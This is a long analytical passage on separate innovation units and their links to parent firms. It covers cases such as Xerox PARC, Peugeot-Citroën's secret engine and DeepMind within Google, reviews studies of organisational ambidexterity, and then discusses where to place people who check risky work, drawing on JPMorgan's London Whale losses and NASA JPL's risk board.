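Unlike IBM, which sold a product its separate team had developed, Xerox is famous for a laboratory whose best ideas made money for other firms. It opened the Palo Alto Research Center, or PARC, in California in 1970, across the country from its copier engineers in New York State. By 1973 researchers there had built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a graphical screen. They also developed Ethernet, a way of connecting computers in an office. Xerox used Altos internally but didn't turn them into a commercial product, and Apple and others later sold computers based on similar ideas.

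Distance from the copier business saved Xerox's laser printer project and did not stop the company from selling the result. This counts against the common view that PARC's work went unused because its researchers in Palo Alto were too far removed from the managers in the east. Gary Starkweather had the idea for the printer at a Xerox research site near Rochester, New York, close to the copier business, where his manager wanted him to drop it. He moved to PARC in 1971 and built a working printer there. Xerox began selling its 9700 laser printer in 1977, and the business earned the company billions of dollars.

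The printer suited Xerox better than the Alto did. A laser printer is largely a copier that takes its image from a computer instead of a sheet of paper. Xerox could make it with copier parts, service it with copier technicians and sell it to firms that already had its copiers. A personal computer needed software, a different kind of sales force and a much lower price, and no established division at Xerox stood to gain from it.

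Price and timing mattered as well. In 1981 Xerox tried to sell the Star, a successor to the Alto. A Star workstation cost more than $16,000 and was most useful when networked with several others, while a basic IBM PC, launched the same year, cost less than $1,600. By then Xerox had a development group turning PARC's ideas into products, so the lack of such a group doesn't explain the Star's poor sales.

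Some of PARC's researchers had more commercial success after leaving. Robert Metcalfe, who had helped invent Ethernet, founded 3Com and sold network equipment for other companies' computers. John Warnock and Charles Geschke founded Adobe, which licensed printing software to other manufacturers. Xerox earned its money from complete machines, and both businesses would have helped its competitors. Closer ties between PARC and headquarters might only have led Xerox to reject these businesses sooner.

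Distance may still have done some harm. Managers who had used an Alto every day might have fought for it, and researchers who met customers might have designed something cheaper. But PARC's record doesn't support a general rule that a laboratory's distance determines whether its work is adopted. A firm that wants to use a separate laboratory's results needs to know which part of the business could sell them, or be willing to build a new unit that can.

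A more recent case suggests that a poor fit can also be technical. Sandvik's metal-cutting business put its work on digital manufacturing into a new unit, outside the four companies that were supposed to use the results. Eklinder-Frick, Fremont and colleagues interviewed 18 managers during the project for *Digitalization through Skunk Works Innovation*. The unit gained freedom at the start but built its system around technology that didn't work with the companies' existing IT.

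### How a team turns against its parent

A skunkworks has to return its people to the company, as well as its products. In *The interplay of product and process in skunkworks identity work*, Oliver and Cole (2019) studied how one skunkworks team at an international consumer products company came to see itself, and how that affected its relations with the company. They followed the team for 35 months and interviewed members again about 15 years later.

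At first, the team's members were loyal critics who admired the company's past, complained about its present and imagined a better future for it. When the product began to look promising, they defined themselves as fast, flat and open, and thought the company was none of these. They came to see the team as a threat to the company, though they still talked of helping it recover its roots. When the product later ran into difficulties, the team became more hierarchical, somewhat like the company, but its members increasingly thought of it as an organisation in its own right.

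The University of Sydney's *How to prevent success from breeding failure*, Oliver's summary for managers, calls the team TechPlus. The company ignored or pushed aside the team's growing sense of difference. TechPlus launched its product on time and with much fanfare, which made colleagues elsewhere jealous. When the company tried to bring the team back in, all but one of its members resigned, and the company lost nearly everyone who knew how to make the next product.

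The company tried again some years later with a second team. It rehired two people from TechPlus, gave outside partners much of the specialised work, and kept telling both sides that they depended on each other. Oliver reports that the hostility didn't return. Because the company changed several things at once, nobody can say which of them helped. A friendlier team may also be less driven, because opposition to the parent company was part of what made the first team work so hard.

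Lockheed avoided this problem by never dissolving the unit. Rich says that many people turned down promotions elsewhere in the company to stay with Johnson, who declined the presidency of a Lockheed company three times. Such devotion is useful in a permanent unit, but it becomes a reason to resign when a firm copies the Skunk Works for a single project and intends to break up the team after two or three years.

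### Peugeot-Citroën's secret engine

Oltra and colleagues studied a team whose ties to senior leadership were about as strong as possible. In 2010, engineers at PSA Peugeot-Citroën, the French carmaker, proposed a hybrid car that would store energy in compressed air instead of a large battery. Most of the company's innovation committee firmly opposed it, but Philippe Varin, the chairman, and Guillaume Faury, the head of research and development, overruled them. Faury, who had worked in aviation and knew about skunkworks, moved the project to a secret site 30 km from headquarters.

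The team's leader, Karim Mokkadem, reported directly to Faury, without the usual two layers of management between them. He could take PSA's best engineers, but he couldn't tell them what they would be working on, so recruits had to trust the reputations of the people who had already joined. A recruit's old boss learned of the move in a message from top management, which didn't say where the person was going. New members signed a special contract whose purpose was psychological, since it added nothing to their existing contract, according to the manager who wrote it.

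Decisions were quick and final. The whole team discussed technical problems together, and people could comment on work outside their speciality. The project grew from about 10 people to 180. It produced a prototype every six months, while PSA's ordinary innovation projects took 12 to 18 months. The company applied for more than 80 patents.

Supervision was lighter than at Lockheed. Mokkadem reported to Faury, but one manager on the team said Faury didn't monitor its decisions, and the members largely supervised themselves at a weekly technical meeting. The prototypes frequently showed everyone whether the engine worked, but much less about whether PSA could build it at a sensible cost or whether customers would want it.

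PSA never sold a car with the technology. Oltra and colleagues attribute this to efficiency problems and say the project paid too little attention to customers' needs. They still consider the project a success in developing the technology, which is fair if PSA wanted to learn whether its engineers could do that. But Faury had demanded that the team prepare for mass production, and by that standard it failed. PSA's finances had been weak since 2008, and both sponsors left the company before the project ended in 2015. Either might have kept a promising engine out of production, so the case can't show that isolation caused the failure.

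The staff's return also went badly. Team members were reluctant to go back to their old jobs. One of the most enthusiastic engineers was among the first to leave the company, because he feared he couldn't readjust to its bureaucracy. PSA did not set up any more skunkworks.

Oltra and colleagues use this case to recommend seven personnel practices for secret projects, including discreet recruitment, very open job descriptions and judging people by their creativity. They saw the secret recruitment in full operation, but they recommend some of the other practices, such as hiring especially flexible people, mainly because these seemed to suit the project. They interviewed eight people from the team and five from elsewhere in PSA, all after the company had made the project public. The study had no comparison team working without these practices, so it can't show which habits made the team fast.

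### DeepMind within Google

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, began as a separate unit and later became central to its parent's business. For years it had its own leadership and published research with no obvious commercial product, such as programs that play the board game Go. Google also had an AI research group inside the company, Google Brain.

DeepMind's founders wanted more independence than this. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had negotiated with Google for years for more autonomy, including a legal structure like those used by non-profit groups. Google ended the talks that spring without agreeing. Johnson and Estridge had wanted freedom to work faster, whereas DeepMind's founders reportedly thought that no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Their proposal was therefore partly about the dangers of the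 technology, and it would have limited the power of the executives a skunkworks relies on for protection.

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, took charge of the combined laboratory, Google DeepMind. The merger put Google's leading AI researchers and much of its computing power to work on one family of models, Gemini. In 2026 Google DeepMind still develops those models, which Google builds into its search engine and other products. The laboratory also has its own safety teams.

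Caution about errors and a profitable search business probably delayed Google's chatbot more than the location of either DeepMind or Google Brain. Google kept DeepMind at a distance, but Brain was inside the company, close to its products. Researchers at Google, several of them in Brain, published the transformer in 2017, the design that ChatGPT and most later language models depend on, and Google still didn't release a chatbot before OpenAI did.

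The merger did change the purpose of DeepMind's research. Google now needs regular improvements to models it already sells. That work is mostly exploitation in March's sense, though it includes a good deal of exploration. The laboratory has gained money, computing power and a route to users. In exchange, its leaders have to meet the release dates of a competitive business, and there is no longer a separate DeepMind whose researchers can ignore those dates.

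### The failures nobody writes down

Most of these units are well known because they produced something remarkable, so they are a poor guide to how often separation works. Oltra and colleagues note that researchers can rarely observe a secret project while it is running, and that firms won't let them describe one that fails. They got access to PSA's project only because one of them held a post that the company sponsored.

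The surviving stories can make skunkworks look more successful than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that firms set up 100 skunkworks and 20 succeed. Historians and business schools record 90% of the successes but only 10% of the failures. Readers then find 18 successes and 8 failures, and conclude that skunkworks succeed about 69% of the time instead of 20%. If ordinary projects also succeed 20% of the time, separation has made no difference, but these readers will think it helps a lot.

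Some failures become public because they lose so much money. Rita McGrath, who writes on business strategy, calls the record of separate ventures "spotty" and lists several disasters, including Samsung's cars, Kodak's drugs, $600 million that Federal Express lost on a service called Zapmail, and Exxon's $4 billion oil shale venture. She blames these failures on giving ventures enough money and influence to become empires of their own. Her list has the opposite bias, toward failure, because she chose ventures that had flopped. The recent losses on Lockheed's classified programme became public because a company with public shareholders has to report them, whereas a privately owned firm could have kept a similar failure to itself.

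*Managing Lockheed's Skunk Works* quotes Johnson's complaint about the shortage of successful imitators: "Very seldom has the formula been followed." He may have been right, because firms find it much easier to rent a building than to cut a project's staff by three-quarters or give one manager nearly complete control. But his explanation makes the formula hard to test, because its defenders can blame any failure on a broken rule. A fairer test would compare separate units, chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out, with ordinary projects of similar difficulty.

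## What studies across firms found

None of the studies that compare many firms was quite that test, because researchers couldn't choose which projects a company set apart. But the studies cover dozens or hundreds of projects and firms, and some count failures as well as successes. Overall, the results favour separate units with good links to the rest of the firm. The results vary more on which links matter, and the best survey evidence is about whether top managers get along with one another, not whom the unit reports to.

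### Thirty-five attempts at a breakthrough

O'Reilly and Tushman studied 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation in nine industries. They grouped the attempts by how each was organized and recorded whether it had reached its goals.

| Design | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a functional department | 7 | 25% |
| Cross-functional team | 9 | None |
| Separate unit without a senior tie | 4 | None |
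| Separate unit with a senior tie | 15 | More than 90% |

A quarter of the seven attempts inside departments is 1.75, so one or two of them must have succeeded, as must at least 14 of the 15 separate units with a senior tie. Luck is a poor explanation for the gap. If 16 of the 35 attempts had succeeded regardless of design, the chance of 14 or more of those successes being among the 15 separate units with a senior tie would be less than one in a million.

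Existing products also held steady or gained on competitors almost every time a firm used a separate unit with ties to senior managers, and they often lost ground under the other designs. O'Reilly and Tushman think this is because senior managers can pass cash, staff and customers to the new unit while everyone else runs the old business.

It is less certain that the design caused the success. The researchers used a generous standard, counting an attempt as successful if it sold well or if the firm put what it had learned to practical use. Peugeot-Citroën's secret engine might have met that standard. Failure may also cause the loss of a senior tie, because executives tend to lose interest in a project that is going badly. A researcher who arrives afterwards will find a failed unit with no senior support and may conclude that the lack of support caused the failure. Only four attempts were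 classed as having no senior tie, so a couple of cases like this would weaken the comparison considerably.

O'Reilly and Tushman report one exception. Ordinary departments did as well as separate units with a tie to senior leadership when the innovation was meant to replace an existing product directly. This makes sense because a replacement can often keep the same customers, sales staff and factories, and the department's managers need a successor to the product they are about to lose. But at most two attempts inside departments succeeded in the whole sample, so the exception is based on very few cases.

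### What USA Today changed

USA Today's online service, USAToday.com, had struggled despite being represented on the publisher's executive team. When the publisher, Tom Curley, reorganised the service, he changed much more than its reporting line.

In 1999 he decided that the newspaper, the website and the 21 local television stations owned by its parent company, Gannett, should share their news. The next year he put a supporter of this plan in charge of the website and hired an outsider to build a television unit. The website's staff remained younger than the newspaper's reporters and worked faster and more collaboratively.

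Curley also dismissed several senior executives who didn't share his commitment to the plan. He replaced the remaining executives' bonuses, which had depended on their own unit's results, with a common bonus that depended on growth across all three media. Promotions and pay began to depend partly on whether people shared their stories.

Print reporters had a reputation for hoarding stories, so the heads of the three units trained them in broadcasting and gave them video cameras. A new network editor helped them adapt their work for television and the web. The reporters accepted the change when they saw they would reach a bigger audience and might appear on screen. USA Today made $60 million, partly from its website, during the internet slump, when other newspapers' profits fell sharply.

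Curley changed the strategy, the people, the pay and the daily routine at about the same time, so nobody can say how much the structure contributed.

### Projects that switched design

USA Today was one of several firms that changed how a project was organized partway through. O'Reilly and Tushman found eight initiatives that moved to a separate unit tied to senior leadership, and seven of them improved substantially. Three initiatives moved away from that structure, and two of them got substantially worse.

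These changes are useful evidence because they show the same project under two structures. If executives just gave the best structure to the best projects, changing the structure shouldn't improve a mediocre one. But firms usually reorganise a project when it is disappointing them, and a project at a low point will often recover somewhat anyway. A reorganisation also tends to bring a new leader, more money and several months of the chief executive's attention.

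Tushman and colleagues later followed 22 innovations in 13 business units. Results again improved after a move to this design and worsened after a move away from it. Separate units with a tie to senior leadership also did better than spin-outs, the arrangement that the website's first head had wanted. The analysis was more careful than in the earlier project, but all five researchers had worked on that project and the two samples probably overlap, so the later work adds less than an independent study would.

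### Which links carry the effect

Case comparisons can't easily separate the effects of different kinds of link, since firms like USA Today introduce several at once. In *Structural Differentiation and Ambidexterity*, Jansen, Tempelaar and colleagues (2009) tried to separate them with a survey. In 2005 they wrote to the executive directors of 4,000 randomly chosen private firms, and 452 described their firm's structure and internal links. A year later the researchers asked the same directors about innovation, and 230 sent usable answers.

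The directors rated statements on a seven-point scale. The statements on separation included "Innovation and production activities are structurally separated within our organization" and one about the firm having units focused on either the short term or the long term. Those on exploration covered selling completely new products and using new opportunities in new markets, and those on exploitation covered small adjustments to existing products and greater efficiency. A firm's ambidexterity score was the sum of its exploration and exploitation scores.

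Firms with more separation had higher ambidexterity scores a year later. Jansen and colleagues then asked whether certain links mediated this relationship, meaning that separation leads a firm to build a link, which then helps the firm explore and exploit. Each number in this table is how many standard deviations one score tends to rise when the other rises by one standard deviation.

| Link | What directors rated | From separation to the link | From the link to ambidexterity |
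|---|---|---|---|
| Shared rewards | Whether top managers' pay depends on the whole firm's results | 0.30 | 0.06, not significant |
| Senior team cohesion | Whether top managers get along and support each other | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Formal links between units | Whether the firm uses cross-unit teams, job rotation and temporary workgroups | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Informal contact | Whether employees can easily talk to anyone in the firm | 0.12, not significant | 0.17 |

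A mediator has to be something that separated firms have more of and that helps firms explore and exploit. Only senior team cohesion and formal links between units met both conditions. Informal contact helped, but separated firms had no more of it than others. Shared rewards were more common in separated firms but didn't seem to help. This fits poorly with O'Reilly and Tushman's account, because USA Today and Ciba Vision both began paying executives for the whole company's performance. Jansen and colleagues suggest that a shared bonus may encourage effort without getting executives to settle the conflicts between old and new work.

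Jansen and colleagues conclude that separation works indirectly, through these two links, which is a stronger claim than their figures justify. Before the researchers accounted for the links, separation had a coefficient of 0.23. Multiplying the two steps gives 0.03 for cohesion and about 0.05 for formal links, so together they carry about a third of the effect. With all four links included, separation still has a direct coefficient of 0.11, nearly half of the original effect. That is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 230 firms, but a larger sample might have confirmed it.

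The survey's result for formal links is compatible with the very poor record of cross-functional teams in O'Reilly and Tushman's sample, because the teams had different tasks. In O'Reilly and Tushman's sample, teams had to produce the breakthrough themselves while their members remained inside the established organisation. In the survey, teams and workgroups connected units that already existed. A firm can reasonably use teams to connect units without relying on cross-functional teams to produce breakthroughs.

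The survey also gives only limited support for a tie to senior leadership. The researchers asked directors how well the top managers worked together, but didn't ask whom a new unit reported to. IBM's personal computer team reported directly to the chief executive while other executives resented it, and a firm like that would probably have scored badly on cohesion.

Jansen and colleagues also tested whether separation and these links together had a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects, as they should if separation helped only in well-connected firms. They found no such combined effect. In *Managing Corporate Venturing*, a doctoral thesis that two of Jansen's co-authors supervised, Burgers (2008) concluded instead that firms should combine autonomy with integration to engage more in creating new businesses. The two studies used different outcomes, which may be enough to explain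 the disagreement.

Many of the 230 firms were also quite unlike a company deciding where to put a research laboratory. The firms in the sample had about 520 employees on average, and roughly one in six was in construction. A director could raise the firm's separation score by agreeing that line and staff departments were clearly separated, which is true of many firms that have never done exploratory work. The survey is therefore better evidence about specialised departments in general than about separate research units such as Xerox PARC or Lockheed's Skunk Works.

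### The case for keeping both kinds of work together

Advocates of contextual ambidexterity think a firm can get both kinds of work from the same people. In *The Antecedents, Consequences, and Mediating Role of Organizational Ambidexterity*, Gibson and Birkinshaw (2004) argued that this depends on four features of a unit's working environment: stretch, discipline, support and trust. Stretch means people aim for more than they have to, and discipline means they keep their commitments.

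They tested this with data from 4,195 people in 41 business units. Units with more of these features were better at combining alignment (everybody's work serves the same goals) with adaptability (the unit can change its work quickly when conditions change). Units that combined the two better also tended to perform better.

According to Hill's summary, an earlier study found that NUMMI, a California car plant that used Toyota's production system, handled model changes well because its workers could do both routine and non-routine tasks. The plant had standard procedures for changing its other procedures, involved production workers in improving their own jobs, and let people switch between the two kinds of work. It also assigned some non-routine work to separate groups, so even this leading example of integration used a little separation. The researchers gave much of the credit to training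 and trust.

Gibson and Birkinshaw had about 100 respondents per unit, which is much better than asking one director about a whole firm. But they compared only 41 units, and adaptability is a much broader quality than exploration. A unit that quickly rearranges its deliveries when customers complain is adaptable, though it may never invent anything. O'Reilly and Tushman looked only at attempts at breakthroughs. Ordinary units may well be good at adapting and still struggle to produce a radically new technology.

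The two camps still disagree about whether the same people can do both kinds of work well. *Structural and contextual approaches to ambidexterity*, which pooled 114 studies from 1991 to 2017 covering 33,492 organisations, suggests that the answer depends on the industry. Separation helped firms of every size balance exploration and exploitation, and it helped more in high-technology industries, but service firms did better without it. A plausible reason is that in many services the people who deal with customers also deliver the product, so a separate group has less to work on by itself. A chip company's research team, by contrast, can do a lot before it needs the sales department.

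In Jansen and colleagues' survey, easy informal contact was associated with more exploration and exploitation whether or not the firm separated its units. A company can combine separation with informal contact, for example by setting up a separate laboratory and making it normal for an engineer there to telephone someone in the main factory.

### Managers who change the design

All these comparisons treat a project's design as something senior managers choose. Zimmermann, Raisch and Cardinal (2018), in *Managing Persistent Tensions on the Frontline*, studied what happened after that choice. Between 2006 and 2009 they interviewed 51 people about ten initiatives at three Central European companies: a carmaker, a food group and an electrical engineering firm. They gave the companies invented names.

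Four initiatives took existing products to new customers, and senior managers ran these through the firm's ordinary departments. The other six developed new products for existing customers, and senior managers gave them separate structures. They also partly offset each choice, giving the integrated initiatives some freedom to suit their new customers and the existing business some oversight of the separate ones. These compromises caused much of the trouble.

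AutoSmall, the carmaker's small-car project, seated its engineers next to those working on the parent's other cars. But it had its own brand and had hired marketing staff from outside, so the parent's engineers saw it as an outsider and were slow to help. So its managers adopted the parent's way of developing cars, including a rule that engineers look for an existing solution inside the company before designing a new one. Cooperation improved, but the marketing staff then found it hard to think differently from the parent. The managers gathered some independent-minded executives into a "virtual management team" to run the brand, and had engineers and marketers meet every month to settle their differences.

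The ElectroTech initiative had the opposite problem, because oversight by the company's established divisions made it hard to experiment. Its job was to find radically new technologies, and it had innovation centres in Asia, Europe and the United States with their own experts. But senior managers had made the divisions its customers. Staff were also used to thinking on a large scale and ignored small technologies until these had grown into threats. To change this, the initiative's managers joined networks of start-ups. Later they involved the divisions more closely again, this time in judging markets and setting targets, because many of the engineers had never met a customer.

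Two of the failures show what can happen when managers fail to correct the design. AutoComp was a separate unit for inventing car components, but most of its engineers were on temporary loan from the corporate research department, which also supervised it. The department's heads put one of their own people in charge, gave him the final say, and eventually absorbed the teams. By then AutoComp was mostly recombining existing components. FoodSyst, which developed a drinks machine, became too independent. The food group's regional managers had little experience of selling machines and gave up trying to oversee FoodSyst, and the group made it a fully autonomous business.

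Zimmermann and colleagues classed FoodSyst as a failure only because it no longer served the food group's existing market. They judged each initiative by whether it had combined exploration and exploitation as intended, not by its commercial results, so a highly profitable venture could still count as a failure.

By this test, four of the six separate initiatives and three of the four integrated ones succeeded. In O'Reilly and Tushman's study, by contrast, separate units with a senior tie nearly always succeeded and the other designs hardly ever did. The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, because the senior managers here had tried to match each design to its task. That matching may partly explain the difference, since an initiative that needs the parent's technology has good reason to stay close to it.

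Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that the managers running an initiative matter more than the design they inherit. Many of their interviewees were those managers, who had good reason to stress their own contribution, though the researchers also interviewed corporate executives and checked internal documents. With three failures among ten cases, they can't show that a particular practice explains why some initiatives succeeded. AutoComp's managers also tried to create a more open culture, but they had no control over who staffed the unit or for how long, so an initiative may need a reasonable design as much as it needs good managers.

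### How much autonomy a project needs

Burgers's thesis recommends giving projects more autonomy the further they are from what the parent firm already knows. Executives can give useful advice on a project close to their own business, but may do more harm than good if they try to direct one far from it.

Burgers also separates knowledge of technology from knowledge of markets, because a project can be familiar in one and new in the other. With AutoSmall, for example, the carmaker knew how to build cars but not how to sell them to fashion-conscious city drivers. Such a project may need freedom in marketing and close supervision in engineering, which a single level of autonomy can't provide.

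The right amount of autonomy also changes over time. In Burgers's studies of individual projects, the effects of autonomy and relatedness on performance differed between developing a product and bringing it to market. In a carmaker's unit studied by Zimmermann and colleagues, developers were paid differently from marketing managers and had broader decision rights, which became a serious problem once the two groups had to work closely together. The company aligned their contracts in 2003. It also learned to keep a radical project's leader in place until launch, because changing leaders created a break between early development and production.

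*Corporate venture management in SMEs* (Gard, 2015) surveyed 87 managers of new ventures inside German IT consulting firms and measured their freedom to choose goals separately from their freedom to choose methods. Managers with strategic autonomy can start research or enter a new market without asking anyone. Managers with job autonomy can set the team's methods and schedule and decide how to evaluate its work. Letting managers decide how to evaluate their own team's work is reasonable when only the firm's money is at stake, but much harder to defend when the work could hurt outsiders.

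In *Managing Autonomy in Industrial Research and Development*, Gambardella, Khashabi and Panico give two reasons for a firm to let researchers make decisions. Researchers usually understand their problem better than their managers do, and people often work harder on a project they control. These reasons have opposite implications for whether a firm should give researchers more or less autonomy when it gives their project more resources to make them productive.

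The data showed a U-shaped pattern. Researchers had more autonomy on projects with very few or very many of these resources than on those in between. Gambardella and colleagues treat this as suggestive evidence that both reasons apply. The pattern describes how much freedom firms grant, which isn't necessarily how much they should grant. But it counts against a simple rule that a firm should tighten control as its investment grows.

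### How large the overall effect is

A firm that separates its units and links them well may still earn nothing extra from doing so. Researchers have done many studies on whether ambidextrous firms perform better, and have pooled the results in several meta-analyses to estimate the average effect.

In the best-known of these, *Organizational ambidexterity and performance* (2013), Junni, Sarala and colleagues found that the effect depended heavily on how researchers had measured it. Kerry and DeSimone (2019), in *Learning organizational ambidexterity*, give the 2013 paper's overall corrected estimate as a correlation of 0.06 between ambidexterity and performance. If both followed a bell curve, about 52% of the firms with above-average ambidexterity would also have above-average performance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

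An average like this can hide larger effects in some places and none in others. Junni and colleagues found stronger effects in studies that used perceptual measures of performance, meaning people's opinions of how well their firm is doing. *Factors affecting the effect of exploitation and exploration on performance*, which pooled 102 studies, also found that results varied with the data source and the performance measure, as well as with region, firm size and sector. Some of this variation is probably real. But a director who is proud of the firm will tend to rate both its innovation and its performance highly, so the two ratings will rise together even if neither innovation nor performance affects the other.

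Researchers also disagree about how to calculate ambidexterity. Some add a firm's scores for exploration and exploitation, some multiply them, and others use the gap between them to measure imbalance. Three invented firms show how much the choice of method matters.

| Firm | Exploration | Exploitation | Sum | Product | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
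| C | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A and B tie if researchers add the scores, while B comes first if they multiply them. If they use only the gap between the scores, B ties with C, which does very little of either activity. Jansen and colleagues tried all three methods and chose addition because it best predicted the directors' ratings of performance. They got similar results with multiplication, so their main findings don't depend on that choice. Across the whole literature, though, an average effect of ambidexterity partly combines results from measures of different things.

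Kerry and DeSimone's more basic criticism is that most statistical models leave out how exploration and exploitation, in theory, feed each other: discoveries become products, which pay for more research. They therefore regard the existing estimates as confounded or biased. That applies to the small correlation as much as to the large ones, so 0.06 can't be taken as the true value.

### What is left after the discounts

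Relying on one respondent per firm may be less damaging than it sounds. Jansen and colleagues questioned a second manager at 38 firms in the first year and 58 in the second, and the answers largely agreed. Gard compared venture managers' ratings of their own success with those of corporate managers and found almost the same average, so venture managers as a group weren't exaggerating much. But similar averages don't rule out a link between how free managers felt and how highly they rated their ventures. Seven in ten of Gard's ventures weren't yet profitable, so their success was still largely a matter of opinion.

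A bigger problem is that firms choose their own designs. Suppose 20 strong projects each have an 80% chance of success, 20 weak ones each have a 20% chance, and the design has no effect. If executives give ties to senior leadership to 16 of the strong projects and 4 of the weak ones, then on average 68% of the projects with ties will succeed, compared with 32% of the others. Such selection could explain much of O'Reilly and Tushman's result, though it would have to be extreme to explain all of it.

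Even after these discounts, there is reasonably good evidence that firms with separate exploratory units tend to be better at combining exploration and exploitation, particularly in high-technology industries. Researchers have found this in case comparisons, surveys and a pool of more than 100 studies, and these don't all share the same flaws. The advantage shrinks or disappears in services, for direct replacements of existing products, and probably for projects that depend heavily on the parent's own knowledge.

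There is also decent evidence that separate units need links to the rest of the firm, both among ordinary staff and at the top. The simulations of learning in networks support this too. The evidence for a direct reporting line to the chief executive is much weaker. It comes mainly from a few famous cases and a comparison with four unsupported units, while the survey evidence is about whether top managers cooperate. A research head should probably prefer the support of several executives to a reporting line to a powerful sponsor.

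The size of the benefit remains unknown. The success rates in O'Reilly and Tushman's sample are almost certainly too high, and the effect on a typical firm's profits may be very small. This needn't discourage a firm that wants one particular breakthrough, because average profits across thousands of companies don't measure that firm's chances of achieving it.

All these studies measured new products, sales, profits or managers' satisfaction, and none counted accidents or harm to outsiders. On these measures, a unit would have done better by launching a dangerous product on time than by stopping the launch.

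## Where to place the people who check risky work

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, lost at least $6.2 billion through its Chief Investment Office (CIO). The CIO was separate from the bank's main trading business, had its own staff and risk limits, and reported directly to the chief executive. This placement would have suited many research laboratories, but the freedom it gave the CIO helped the unit hide a growing danger for months.

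### JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office

The CIO invested about $350 billion in deposits that the bank hadn't lent to customers. The CIO's head, Ina Drew, reported to the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon. Most of the money was in fairly safe bonds, but a few traders in London also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can repay their debts. The bank described this portfolio as insurance against a downturn.

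In late 2011 senior managers told the CIO to reduce the capital tied up in the portfolio. Selling would have meant accepting losses, so the traders bought more derivatives that they hoped would offset the ones they held. The portfolio grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later. One trader's positions were so large that people at other firms called him the London Whale.

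In *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the portfolio broke the CIO's risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. Managers tended to raise the limit, ignore the breach or find fault with the measure.

One of these limits applied to value at risk, an estimate of the most a portfolio should lose on 95 days out of 100. In January the CIO's value at risk rose enough to push the whole bank over its limit. Dimon approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit, and at the end of the month the CIO switched to a new model that roughly halved its own estimate. The bank first reported that the CIO's value at risk had averaged $67 million that quarter. After returning to the old model, it corrected the average to $129 million for the same positions.

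An employee of the CIO had built the new model. The bank's task force reported in January 2013 that staff ran it by copying numbers by hand between spreadsheets, and that one formula was wrong. The formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which made each change look half as large as it was. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or 4.8%, instead of 10/105, or 9.5%.

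The CIO had people whose job was to catch such things. But its risk committee rarely met, and the regular attendees all came from the CIO. The task force found that some of the CIO's risk managers didn't consider themselves independent enough of the business to ask hard questions or take their worries to the bank's central risk staff. When another of the bank's measures projected a possible portfolio loss of $6.3 billion in a year, a senior risk manager in the CIO dismissed the figure as garbage.

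The traders also chose the prices they used to value their own positions, and from January they picked increasingly flattering ones. A small valuation group inside the CIO was supposed to check these prices, but it accepted them. JPMorgan later cut its reported profit for the quarter by $459 million. The bank's internal auditors criticised the CIO's controls in a report dated 30 March, a week after Drew ordered the traders to stop trading.

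The Senate inquiry also found that the bank had left the portfolio's results out of some reports to its regulator and had misinformed investors. Dimon told analysts in April that the affair was a "tempest in a teapot". He was in direct contact with Drew, but most of what he heard from her came from the people who had taken the risk.

JPMorgan still made a profit of about $21 billion in 2012, so its shareholders could absorb the loss. A weaker bank might have passed some of it on to the public, which insures American deposits. The case is unusually well documented because the loss was so large, but we can't tell from one bank how often independent units go wrong this way.

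### What checkers see and what they say

Some of the people who checked risky work at JPMorgan were close to the traders but reluctant to challenge them, while others were freer to object but knew too little. This is the usual trade-off in deciding where to place people who assess or stop others' risky work. A checker who sits with a team hears about a problem while the team is still arguing about it, and understands the shortcuts behind a reassuring chart. But that checker also eats lunch with the team, wants it to succeed and may depend on its manager for a bonus. A checker from another department can be blunter, but often sees only what the team chooses to write down, after the important decisions have been made.

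A checker prevents harm only by noticing a problem in time, reporting it, and getting somebody to act. If these steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of stopping a problem is the product of their three chances of success. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Arrangement | Notices in time | Speaks up | Managers act | Problem stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded, with pay set by the team's manager | 80% | 40% | 70% | 22% |
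| Independent and distant | 40% | 90% | 70% | 25% |
| Embedded, with pay set by an independent department | 75% | 80% | 70% | 42% |

The first two arrangements do about equally badly, for opposite reasons. The third does better because a firm can have a good deal of both embedding and independence. Embedding determines where checkers sit and what they can see, while independence depends on who pays them, who can dismiss them and who sets their budget. The firm probably can't have both in full, because a checker who spends every day with a team may grow fond of it, whoever pays them.

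A hold right, which lets checkers stop the work, would raise the chance that managers act. But if a firm blames checkers for every accident and never for a delay, they have reason to stop harmless work, and the people whose work they stop will learn to tell them less.

### Risk experts at a space laboratory, a utility and a bank

*Managing Risks* (Kaplan and Mikes, 2012) argues that where a checker should sit also depends on how quickly the risk changes. The paper focuses mainly on strategy risks, which a firm takes on deliberately because it expects a reward. Rules can deal with bribery or careless maintenance, but an engineer can't use them to work out which daring design will succeed. For that, a firm needs someone to argue with the engineer, and the paper describes three ways to provide such a person.

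At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds NASA's planetary spacecraft, a risk review board of independent outside experts challenges each project's design and its plans for dealing with failure. "We tear each other apart," says Chris Lewicki, a member of the board. The full board needs to meet only once or twice a year, because a spacecraft takes years to build and the laws of physics don't change in the meantime. The head of the board also meets the project's leader every quarter.

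JPL's board also decides how much money each project must hold in reserve, from 10–20% of its estimated cost for a simple extension of an earlier mission to 50–75% for a component that has never worked even on Earth. A new component estimated at $40 million would therefore need another $20–30 million in reserve. JPL has postponed or cancelled projects that couldn't afford the reserve. This requirement gives the board real influence without making it approve every drawing, and it makes teams budget before launch for risks they may have underestimated.

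At Hydro One, a Canadian electricity company, risks build up slowly through many small decisions in different departments, and no expert knows enough to find them all. Its chief risk officer, John Fraser, acts as a facilitator. He runs dozens of workshops a year in which employees vote anonymously on how likely each risk is, how much damage it would do, and how good the existing controls are. They then discuss the scores and make someone responsible for each major risk.

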